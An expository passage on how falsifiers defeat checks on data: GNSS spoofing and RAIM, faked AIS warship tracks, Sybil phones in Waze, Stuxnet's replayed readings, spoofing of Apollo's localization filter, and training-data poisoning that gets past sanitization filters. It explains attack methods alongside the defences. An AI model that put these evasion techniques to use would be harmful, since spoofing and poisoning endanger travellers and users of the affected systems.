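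If a single falsifier may control every source, there is a limit to how strongly their reports can support a conclusion. Let d be the probability that, if the bridge is open, such a falsifier makes all the sources report it closed. The probability that every source reports a closure is then at least d if the bridge is open and at most 1 if it is closed. The likelihood ratio in favor of closure therefore can't exceed 1/d, however many reports there are. If d is 1%, the limit is 100 to 1.

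Even unanimous reports may not come close to the ceiling. Suppose independent drivers report a closure 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 30% of the time when it is open, and the falsifier acts only when the bridge is open.

| Unanimous reports of a closure | Evidence with no falsifier | Evidence if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 6 | 729 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
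| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 12 to 1 |

After the sixth report, further agreement weakens the case for closure, because honest drivers make mistakes and some should have disagreed by now. The chance that 44 honest drivers all report a real closure correctly is about 1%, the same as the chance of a falsifier when the bridge is open, so 44 unanimous reports are not evidence either way. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. They observe that people often assume independence in good faith and rarely consider whether the whole system has failed.

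A careful falsifier would add a few dissenting reports. If the false reports disagree as often as honest ones would, the evidence approaches a limit of 100 to 1 as reports accumulate.

Adding a second, separately controlled source can lower d and so raise the ceiling, but adding more records from the same controller can't. If two organisations each have a 1% chance of being under a falsifier's control, these chances are independent, and the falsifier needs both, then d is 0.01% and the ceiling is 10,000 to 1. However, nobody can determine d from the data, and an operator who underestimates it tenfold will overestimate the ceiling tenfold.

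### Does coherence make a story more probable?

Mackenzie's criterion resembles coherentism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. The philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story to defend the value of agreement. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks an innocent suspect at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1% to 10%. If a second witness independently names Smith, it rises to 55%, although each witness is usually wrong.

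Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) argues that such agreement raises the probability only if the witnesses report independently and each has some credibility alone, and that coherence itself guarantees neither condition. If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at 10%. If both pick names at random, it stays at 1%, even though their stories match.

Olsson also proved, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), that even under these conditions, with independent and partly reliable witnesses, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable, all else being equal. Bovens and Hartmann show that one story may be more probable if the witnesses are fairly reliable, and the other if they are less so.

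Coherentists can reply with Laurence BonJour's argument in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a system of beliefs must keep taking in new observations and stay coherent over the long run. On this view, a false system would sooner or later clash with what people observe. A coherentist can add that a story must also fit the facts about its sources. If five reports agree but a log shows that all five came from one desk, the whole body of data fits together badly.

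This reply works well against honest error and against a falsifier who has overlooked the log. It is weaker against one who controls both the log and the new observations, since both will be consistent with the false data. Collecting observations for longer helps only if some of them come from outside the falsifier's control.

### Finding copies among the sources

Sometimes shared mistakes in the data show that sources are not independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, use the fact that a question usually has one true answer but many false ones. Two independent sources may therefore agree because both are right, but they rarely make the same mistake.

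In one small example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Three give the same wrong employer for one researcher, Halevy, because two of them copied the third. The other two correctly list Google. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Removing the two copiers' votes gets four right, and giving more weight to the more accurate databases corrects the fifth.

The method calculates the probability that one source copied from another. Suppose a source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Each true answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. Because the false answers aren't known at first, the program starts with a provisional estimate of them, uses it to look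 for copiers, discounts their votes, improves the estimate, and repeats until the answers settle.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, trying to identify each book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A majority vote found the correct list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying between shops raised this to 83%, and also allowing for the shops' accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. A majority vote among the ten most copied shops was right only 58% of the time, so being widely copied was no sign of quality.

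Copying is common elsewhere too. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) mention errors that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found that checking for copies could make the search for true values ten to a hundred times slower, and looked for faster methods.

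A deliberate falsifier can avoid looking like a copier. Dong and colleagues also simulated a group of false sources that tried to overturn true answers given by 25 other sources. The results depended less on the size of the group than on how its members behaved:

- When the false sources copied all their answers from one of their number, even 1,000 of them couldn't overturn a single true answer.
- When they copied only 80% of their answers and chose the rest at random, about 500 were enough to overturn one.
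- When they copied only half, they looked independent, and six were enough.
- When the leading false source was accurate on every other question and the rest copied 80% of their answers, four were enough to overturn one answer. Overturning five took more than 700.

The last result suggests that a reputation for accuracy is most useful to a falsifier who saves it for one important lie. The method makes falsification harder, but it needs enough honest, independent sources to compare with the copies. If one party controls every source, it can vary the minor details as much as honest sources would.

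### Operation Fortitude

British intelligence came close to controlling every source in 1944. The Allies planned to invade France at Normandy, and Operation Fortitude South was meant to persuade Germany that the main landing would come further north, in the Pas de Calais. It centred on the First US Army Group, a force supposedly waiting in south-east England. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by Britain's Security Service (MI5), the group included 11 divisions and 150,000 men who didn't exist.

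*Fortitude South*, an article by the American officer Ricklefs, lists aerial reconnaissance, spies and the interception of radio signals as Germany's three main ways to check on the Allies' preparations. The Allies supplied each with pieces of the same false picture. They built dummy tanks, landing craft and oil depots for German aircraft to photograph, and signals units broadcast the radio traffic of an army that wasn't there. They also used a captured German general as an honest witness. Before he went home through Sweden, he saw real troops in England, but his escorts misled him about where he was.

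The spies seemed to be the most independent sources. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard the Germans believed was their agent in Britain, was working for MI5 under the codename GARBO. He and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents, each with a life story, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a talkative American sergeant. Their reports differed as real people's would, but all came from the same office. Between January and the landings in June, the network exchanged more than 500 radio messages with its German controllers in Madrid.

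An honest spy could have contradicted them, but Germany apparently had none. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* reports that intercepted German messages showed no unidentified German agents in Britain. Masterman had chaired the committee in charge of the double agents. His 1945 internal report, published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), claims that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". German aircraft could still observe Britain directly, but Ricklefs notes that Germany's defeat in the Battle of Britain had limited their reach.

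Pujol had also earned the Germans' trust with true reports. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he wrote that a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. MI5 had the letter postmarked before the landings but timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans apologised for the delay and called his reports magnificent. Like the accurate false sources in the simulation, he could then use this reputation to tell one important lie. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings began, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack, on the Pas de Calais, was still to come.

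According to English Heritage, a charity that looks after historic sites in England, the Allies also read intercepted German messages to find out whether the Germans had believed the planted information. This gave them roughly what a falsifier needs to mislead the nonlinear grid estimator, which is knowledge of the other side's current estimate.

The picture was not perfectly consistent. According to Ricklefs, German pilots identified and avoided nearly all the fake airfields. Their discovery might have raised doubts about the rest of the picture, but he describes German intelligence as a set of competing agencies with few outside checks on any of them.

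MI5 states that the Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August to meet the expected invasion. Ricklefs dates the first partial transfer of the army stationed there to 28 July, far too late to have a decisive effect. It is harder to establish how much of this delay Fortitude caused. MI5 is describing its own success, and Masterman hoped that publishing his report would help to restore confidence in the secret services. Both MI5 and Ricklefs say that Hitler already expected the landing at the Pas de Calais. The historian Mary Barbier, quoted in the online *List of British deception formations in World War II*, argues for this reason that the deception's importance "has been overrated". Ricklefs considers its effect positive but impossible to quantify.

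## Falsified live feeds: positions, traffic and machine readings

Misleading a satellite-navigation receiver takes much less work than Operation Fortitude, which needed dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and invented spies. The receiver may use signals from ten satellites, which look like ten separate sources, but they all arrive at one antenna, so a single stronger transmitter nearby can replace them all.

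### How a receiver finds its position

The American GPS and the European Galileo are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which the signal leaves. The receiver subtracts this time from the time of arrival on its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, which gives its distance from the satellite. Receiver clocks are cheap, though, and an error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every distance. Engineers therefore call the result a pseudorange:

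ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + b + eᵢ

Here sᵢ is the position of satellite i, p is the receiver's position, b is the receiver's clock error converted into a distance, and eᵢ is the remaining measurement error. The three coordinates of p and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites.

A fifth satellite makes a consistency check possible. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) finds the position that best fits all the pseudoranges and measures the remaining mismatch, much like the residual test in the power grid. If one satellite's clock is wrong by a millionth of a second, its pseudorange is off by 300 metres, and normally no position fits all five.

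According to *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024), RAIM needs at least five satellites to detect a single fault and six to isolate it. Four pseudoranges will usually fit some position exactly, so a receiver with five satellites gets a perfect fit whichever one it leaves out and can't tell which one is faulty. With six, the remaining five fit a single position only when the receiver has left out the faulty satellite.

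### A full set of counterfeits

Spoofing is sending counterfeit signals that a receiver takes for real. A spoofer who counterfeits every satellite's signal can choose a false position p′ and time the signals to give the pseudoranges that a receiver at p′ would measure. The equations then fit p′ perfectly, and leaving out any satellite gives the same position. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Collaborative RAIM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that RAIM can detect a mixture of genuine and counterfeit signals but fails when the receiver tracks only counterfeits.

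A 2001 study by the Volpe Center, an American transport research institute, warned that subtle spoofing might defeat RAIM. According to *GNSS Spoofing Detection*, specialists published little about the threat until someone built such a spoofer.

Other checks use properties of the radio signals themselves. Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer come from one direction. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, note that a receiver with several antennas can compare the directions, but many vehicles lack the hardware. A single antenna can detect an abnormal surge in signal power, but in cities reflections from buildings also make the power fluctuate and cause many false alarms.

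### Spoofed aircraft and ships

Aircraft now regularly encounter spoofing and jamming, which blocks signals without replacing them. Reported spoofing incidents were 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and jamming incidents were 67% higher, according to Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), a summary of figures from the airlines' trade association. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) instead counts GPS signal losses, which rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This count may miss spoofed receivers that keep reporting a position.

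Pilots' reports also miss most of the interference. From December 2025 to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the events that monitoring detected, according to slides from a workshop of the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO (2026).

A false position spreads quickly through an aircraft's systems. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes an industry working group's finding that the receiver passes it on, typically with a false date, time and altitude. The terrain-warning system may then sound repeated alarms that the crew can't mute. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says this adds to pilots' workload and can make them less responsive to warnings. It also found that some systems don't recover when the aircraft leaves the affected area.

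Many inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations, use GPS to correct their gradual errors, so they are not a fully independent check on it. The blog Techntrek (2026) explains that a false GPS position can enter the inertial system through these corrections and remain after the genuine signal returns. It quotes an FAA warning about lingering effects on both the inertial position and the aircraft's clock.

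Boeing (2026) acknowledges that spoofing can produce misleading guidance without an alert. Several onboard systems compare GPS with other sensors, but Boeing says that engineers designed these checks for signal failures and that nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Cruder spoofing is often noticeable. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the signs include sudden time shifts, disagreement between position displays and false terrain warnings. The European regulator, EASA, says that aircraft can still operate safely without satellite navigation, though with less resilience.

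The available counts for shipping are older. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels.

### Signal authentication and its limits

Satellite operators can also make their signals harder to forge. Galileo has had an operational service for this since July 2025, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite adds a short code to its message, calculated from the message and a secret key, and broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver then recalculates the code and uses a digital signature to confirm that the key came from Galileo. A forger can't produce the right code before the key is public, and afterwards the receiver no longer accepts new messages made with that key. The receiver must know the approximate time from another source, because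 otherwise a forger could present old keys as current.

OSNMA authenticates the message's content, but the receiver uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Someone who records the genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late can therefore change these calculated distances, called pseudoranges, without changing the message. Shen and colleagues also note that authentication prevents direct fabrication but not replay.

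Aldeen and colleagues report that the vast majority of autonomous vehicles in use have older receivers that can't process the authentication data. Authentication also takes time. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) discusses Chimera, a GPS scheme that authenticates the signal at intervals. Between authentications, the vehicle has to judge whether to trust GPS by comparing it with sensors such as wheel counters.

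### Warships in the wrong place

A falsifier can also fake the positions that others see, without interfering with the navigation receiver. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the broadcasts, and tracking services combine them into a map of world shipping.

SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) reports an investigation of false tracks in these data. Analysts had long noticed some obvious errors, such as ships crossing Antarctica or circling in the Utah desert. They had also found realistic tracks from simulated yacht races, which had entered a tracking service's data and spread to its subscribers. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst for SkyTruth and its partner Global Fishing Watch, then came across false tracks showing nine Swedish naval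 vessels sailing south of their base at Karlskrona in February 2021.

The data for the false tracks had an unusual pattern. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* reports that Bergman searched for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels. He confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries, and the rest remain suspected cases.

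A plausibility check on course and speed would probably have accepted many of these tracks. Bergman told the American public radio network NPR, in an interview carried by the local station KENW (2021), that someone had gone to "quite a bit of effort to make them appear plausible". Many of the tracks placed warships in the contested waters around Crimea. One showed the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters, according to a news report reposted by meericksmith (2021) in *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*.

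According to the same report, Bergman exposed the false tracks by comparing them with satellite images of the places where the ships were supposed to be. Engadget adds that all the false data came from shore-based receivers, while satellites recorded the ships' real positions. The falsifier apparently controlled only the shore-based route into the tracking services. RNTF's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) suggests that no false radio broadcasts were involved, in which case somebody entered the tracks directly into the data. Nobody has publicly established who did it.

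Some ships have also broadcast false positions themselves. In 2021, the tanker *Tulip* appeared to spend almost six months off West Africa. Taipei Times (2022) reports that the satellite which should have picked up its signals was often thousands of kilometres away, suggesting that the ship was really in Venezuela. The falsifier had no control over the satellite's position. Internal documents from Venezuela's state oil company showed the ship had loaded 450,000 barrels of fuel oil there.

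### Fake cars and real phones

Traffic maps collect data from many separate phones, which seems to protect them better, but one falsifier may control many of those phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested the navigation app Waze with software that imitated phones in moving cars. They ran the tests on empty rural roads at night and were ready to stop if a real user came near.

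A single slow virtual car was enough to create a traffic jam on an empty road. On a road with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed congestion when the estimated speed fell below 40 mph. To find out how it combined conflicting reports, the researchers sent slow and fast virtual cars past the same point. Their results fitted this formula:

S = (S_major × N_major + S_avg × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

S_major is the speed of the larger group, N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, and S_avg is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. Suppose four real cars pass at 65 mph and a falsifier adds six virtual cars at 30 mph. The ordinary average is 44 mph, which is above the threshold, but the formula gives 35.6 mph and the map shows a jam. Giving extra weight to the larger group protects the estimate against a few odd reports, but it helps a falsifier who can add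 enough virtual cars to form that group.

In the largest test, the researchers ran 1,000 virtual cars from one server along a Texas highway at 15 mph. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the hour-long test. There were no real drivers to contradict it, so the test showed that Waze would accept the devices' data, but not that this data could outweigh data from busy traffic. In a smaller test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast ones, simulating honest drivers, passed every ten minutes.

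Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether the phones had ever been near each other. Waze would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and another report the code it received, which would work only if they were close together. These encounters would gradually link real drivers' phones into a network. A falsifier could easily fake encounters between virtual phones, but could connect them to the rest of the network only by driving real phones around. In a simulation with 10,000 honest users, a falsifier needed at least 500 real phones to hide 1,000 virtual ones.

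In February 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, while Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as congested. Unlike virtual phones, these were real devices with real positions and low speeds, but the inference that 99 slow phones meant 99 slow cars was wrong. Testing whether the phones had been near other phones wouldn't prevent this error, but anyone looking at the street could see that there was no jam.

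Google responded that it could already tell cars from motorcycles in some countries, and joked that it couldn't yet recognise wagons. In April 2016, Waze changed its app to report users' positions only while they were driving and to hide the start and end of each trip. Wang and colleagues welcomed this as a gain for privacy but warned that fake devices remained a problem. Neither company appears to have published a test of its current defences against a large coordinated group.

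### Replayed machine readings

An attacker can make a machine appear to be working normally by recording its readings during normal operation and playing them back later. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes.

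In 2013, Ralph Langner, a German control-system security specialist who analysed the code, described two forms of attack. One closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Before it began, the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then fed to the control system in a loop. The operators' screens showed normal operation, and automatic alarms that relied on the same readings could not detect the rise in pressure. The other attack changed the speed of the rotors and also hid the change from the operators.

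The attacker in the power grid needed the matrix H, or a good substitute, to keep the false readings consistent. Replaying recorded readings requires no such model. The sensors produced those readings together, so they still pass range checks, historical checks and cross-checks.

A replayed recording can show only conditions that have already occurred, and it won't respond if an operator changes a setting. Some defences exploit this lack of response by using hidden test signals. A short loop also repeats its random noise exactly. Genuine sensors would almost never do this for 21 seconds at a time, so a program that looked for exact repetitions could have caught the loop.

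The evidence at the time came from other sources. International inspectors noticed that staff were removing an unusually large number of centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. In June 2010, a Belarusian antivirus company found the software while examining computers in Iran that kept restarting.

### Slow drift

Replay hides a change by showing old readings. A falsifier can also introduce a change so gradually that no single step looks wrong. The historical check in European statistics allows a figure to differ by 10% from the previous period. Because each false value it accepts becomes the baseline for the next, it would accept a 9% rise every period, and the figure would double in about eight periods.

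*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a single false jump of 10 metres with ten false steps of 1 metre in the same direction. The steps add up to the same error but are much harder to detect.

In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys show that someone falsifying a ship's GPS signals can disguise the effect as a slowly changing ocean current. A ship's instruments measure its heading and its speed through the water, and the crew expects these to differ somewhat from its movement over the ground. A false drift of half a knot would look like an ordinary half-knot current, yet after four hours the ship would be two nautical miles off course. A bearing on a lighthouse doesn't depend on GPS, so it would reveal the error.

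Adding up small discrepancies between GPS and another sensor can also expose a drift, just as averaging 1,000 shops' reports can reveal a bias too small to see in any one of them. Aldeen and colleagues cite an inertial monitor of this kind that detected slow deviations of only centimetres. The other sensor serves as the outside reference, so the method works only if the false GPS positions aren't also used to correct it.

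### Cars that combine several sensors

Self-driving cars need to know their position to within centimetres, so they usually combine GPS with an inertial sensor and lidar, a laser scanner whose measurements the car matches to a stored map. Engineers generally expected the other sensors to defeat GPS spoofing by correcting the false position. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo driving system.

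Apollo uses a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the car's position from the inertial sensor and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new GPS or lidar reading. In one dimension, it moves the prediction by P/(P + R) of the distance to the reading, where P is the variance (the squared standard error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. Before using a reading, the filter squares this distance and divides by P + R. It usually treats the reading as an outlier if the result exceeds 3.84, the same threshold as in the three-node grid.

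The protection therefore weakens as the variance of the filter's prediction rises. Suppose a GPS reading has a variance of 0.04 square metres. If the prediction's variance is 0.01, the filter accepts readings up to 44 centimetres from the prediction and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards them, so one false reading can shift the estimate by at most 9 centimetres. If the prediction's variance is 0.16, the filter accepts readings up to 88 centimetres away and moves its estimate four-fifths of the way, so the largest possible shift is 70 centimetres.

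Apollo's filter usually kept the error small. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the best attack Shen and colleagues found moved the position estimate by less than 8 centimetres in ten seconds. But in a recording of a real drive, an attack could cause an error of more than 2 metres in 14% of the ten-second periods, mostly when the uncertainty of the lidar or the filter was higher than usual. The false GPS positions pulled the estimate so far that the filter treated the accurate lidar readings as outliers and stopped using them.

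A falsifier can't see the filter's uncertainty directly, but can watch how the car moves. In the attack the researchers designed, a following vehicle first shifts the car's GPS position slightly to one side. When the car begins to drift towards the lane line, the falsifier takes this as a sign that the filter is vulnerable and increases the shift every second. On one recording, each stage alone worked at most about 14% of the time.

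The combined attack was far more successful. With up to two minutes per attempt and the best settings for each of six recorded drives, chosen afterwards, it shifted the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in about 91% or more. With settings chosen in advance from other drives, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7% respectively. The researchers didn't spoof a real car on a road, and they assumed that the falsifier could track the car's position precisely. Apollo was also the only production-grade system they could test.

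A later defence, described by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, checked the car's estimated position in its lane against the painted lines seen by a camera. On recorded drives, it detected every attack before the car touched the lane line, with no false alarms, and then stopped the car within its lane. It also worked in physical tests on a car-sized vehicle. An earlier method that predicted the car's movement from its control commands did little better than guessing.

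Lane lines are missing at many junctions, but the falsifier can't choose when the filter becomes vulnerable. Of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings, only 15 reached their goal where there were no lane lines. The study didn't consider simultaneous attacks on the positioning system and the camera, describing them as difficult to achieve.

Aldeen and colleagues also use a camera, but compare manoeuvres instead of exact positions. A model trained on images and text describes what the car is doing, such as turning right, and the system raises an alarm if GPS indicates something else. On drives in Alabama with simulated spoofing, it caught every false turn and every case where GPS showed a stationary car as moving. It was 88% to 93% accurate when GPS showed a moving car as stationary. The method isn't designed to catch a slow drift that leaves the apparent manoeuvre unchanged, or false GPS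 data accompanied by matching false data from the car's other sensors.

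## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into a model's training data to change what the model learns. False examples can mislead a system for as long as people use it, whereas a spoofed GPS signal misleads a car only while the spoofer is transmitting and perhaps for a while afterwards. Developers collect much of their training data from strangers, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker may need only a user account.

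### How a model learns from examples

A spam filter is a simple case. Its developers collect emails and label each one as spam or genuine. A linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email and classifies the email as spam if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. One common choice is the hinge loss:

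ℓ = max(0, 1 − y × s)

Here s is the email's score, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for genuine mail. A spam email has a loss of 0 if its score is 2, 0.5 if its score is 0.5, and 4 if its score is −3. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over all the examples.

The loss grows with the size of the mistake, so a few badly fitting examples can change the weights a lot. Suppose an attacker adds emails full of words like "meeting" and "invoice" to a spam filter's training set, labeled "spam". Training raises the weights of those words because this reduces the loss on these emails, and the finished filter then sends genuine business mail to the spam folder.

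Language models also learn by reducing a loss, but their task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label it, and a false document can affect what the model learns just by being in the training data.

### Filters that compare the examples with one another

Developers often remove suspicious examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examines five filters that do this. Each filter treats an example as a point in space. For an email, each coordinate is the number of times a particular word occurs. The filter gives every example a suspicion score and removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

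- **Class centre.** The filter averages the positions of all the spam emails and removes those far from the average. It does the same for genuine mail.
- **Slab.** This filter measures distance from the class centre only along the line that joins the two centres, since that direction separates the classes.
- **Nearest neighbours.** An example is suspicious if even its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.
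- **Loss.** The developer trains a first model on everything, removes the examples that it fits worst, and trains again.
- **Main directions.** The filter finds the few directions in which most of the data vary and removes examples that lie far outside them. The grid detector that learned which combinations of readings hardly vary works on a similar principle.

All five filters define a normal example using the data they are checking, so enough false examples change the definition. Suppose 100 genuine examples have an average position of 0 on a scale, and a filter rejects anything more than 7 from the class average. A falsifier then adds examples at position 8. Adding three moves the average to 0.23, and the filter rejects them because they are 7.77 away. With 30, the average would move to 1.85, and the filter would accept them all because they are only 6.15 away.

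### A certified limit on the damage

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that would hold whatever false examples the falsifier chose. For linear classifiers, with a filter whose accepted region is fixed in advance, they derived this bound:

loss on the clean examples ≤ C(θ) + ε × W(θ)

θ stands for any set of weights that training could have chosen. C(θ) is the average loss of those weights on the clean examples, and W(θ) is their loss on the worst example the filter would accept. ε is the number of false examples divided by the number of clean ones.

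Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and false examples together, so the trained model's total can't exceed θ's. Each false example adds at most W(θ) to θ's total, because the filter would have rejected anything worse. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed θ's total either.

If some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any example the filter accepts, a falsifier who adds 3% false examples can't push the model's average loss on the clean data above 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 8% of the clean examples. If a looser filter accepted examples with a loss of up to 10, the limit would be 32%.

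Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest limit on the damage. The worst examples found during this search form an attack, which shows how close a falsifier could get to that limit. The table gives their results for two sets of images and a set of film reviews, using a filter that combined the class-centre and slab tests.

| Task | False examples added | Error before the attack | Error if the filter knows the true class centres | Error if it estimates them from the poisoned data |
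|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified limit 7%) | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified limit 10%) | 22% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The last two columns differ because the centre shifts. A real developer doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that may be false. Adding 5% or less false data to the images moved the estimated centres so little that the researchers could still certify a low loss.

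The film reviews were vulnerable to even 3% poisoned data because they contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The irrelevant words enlarge the region that the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart, so a falsifier can choose from a wider range of false data that the filter will accept.

The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for performance on training data to carry over to new data, and that the filter removes few important genuine examples. It also has to be calculated from clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage and don't offer it as a guarantee for a system in use. It doesn't cover neural networks, because their training may settle on weights that are far from the best. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer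 Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for exactly certifying unmodified training against a broad class of poisoning attacks. The method relies on a kind of exhaustive mathematical search that can become very slow as problems grow.

### False examples placed close together

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that got past all five filters, in work published in a journal in 2022. They added 3% false examples, about 124 emails, to a set of emails from the company Enron. The error of a spam filter trained on that set rose from 3% to 24%. Adding 3% false examples to the film reviews raised the error there from 12% to 29%.

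The false examples passed because they were similar to one another. A single false email far from all the others gets a high suspicion score, but six nearly identical ones each have five close neighbours. Clustering also helps false examples pass the loss filter. The first model can reduce its loss on the whole cluster by fitting one point, so it fits the cluster well and the filter does not flag it. Similarly, a cluster can shift one of the main directions towards itself.

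The two filters based on class centres are harder to sway with only 3% of the data. Against them, the attack placed the false examples where they would do the most harm within the accepted region. Koh and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, if this region has no dents or holes, false examples at just two positions, one in each class, can achieve whatever a more scattered set could. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since an attacker can add small random variations to the examples and still keep them clustered.

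Earlier attacks, designed without regard to filters, all failed against the same five filters. Koh and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors are suited to catching independent errors but are weak against coordinated ones. The bad-data tests used in the power grid have the same weakness.

The falsifier had advantages that a real one might lack, including a copy of the clean training data and full knowledge of the training method. The filters also worked without human help, and a person reading the false emails might have noticed that they were bags of words with no sentences.

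### How often targeted poisoning works

People are worse at spotting false examples when these are images with tiny alterations and correct labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 kinds of attack. They missed over 86% of the false examples that had altered features and unaltered labels. Some defences compare new data with examples already verified as clean, but these defences fail if the verified examples contain false ones. A single false image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such detector perform worse than random selection.

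Han and colleagues instead give their filter a few examples that an expert has confirmed as false, along with some confirmed as clean. The filter flags training images that resemble the false ones. On a standard set of small photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 false images in every test of attacks aimed at a single picture, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The expert's examples provide information that comparisons within the dataset can't supply, but the filter can't be used until someone has found some of the false images.

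In a targeted attack, the falsifier wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as a single picture, and to behave normally otherwise, so checking the model's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. Researchers usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this average hides large differences between targets. They took 100 pictures of aeroplanes and, by altering 1% of the training images, tried to make a model classify each picture as nine other things in turn, such as a ship. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times.

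The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than four trials out of ten. The difficult targets were mostly pictures that models trained on clean data classified correctly from early in training and with every random starting point. For some false classes, attacks on these pictures succeeded only 47% of the time on average, compared with 94% for pictures that the models had classified less consistently.

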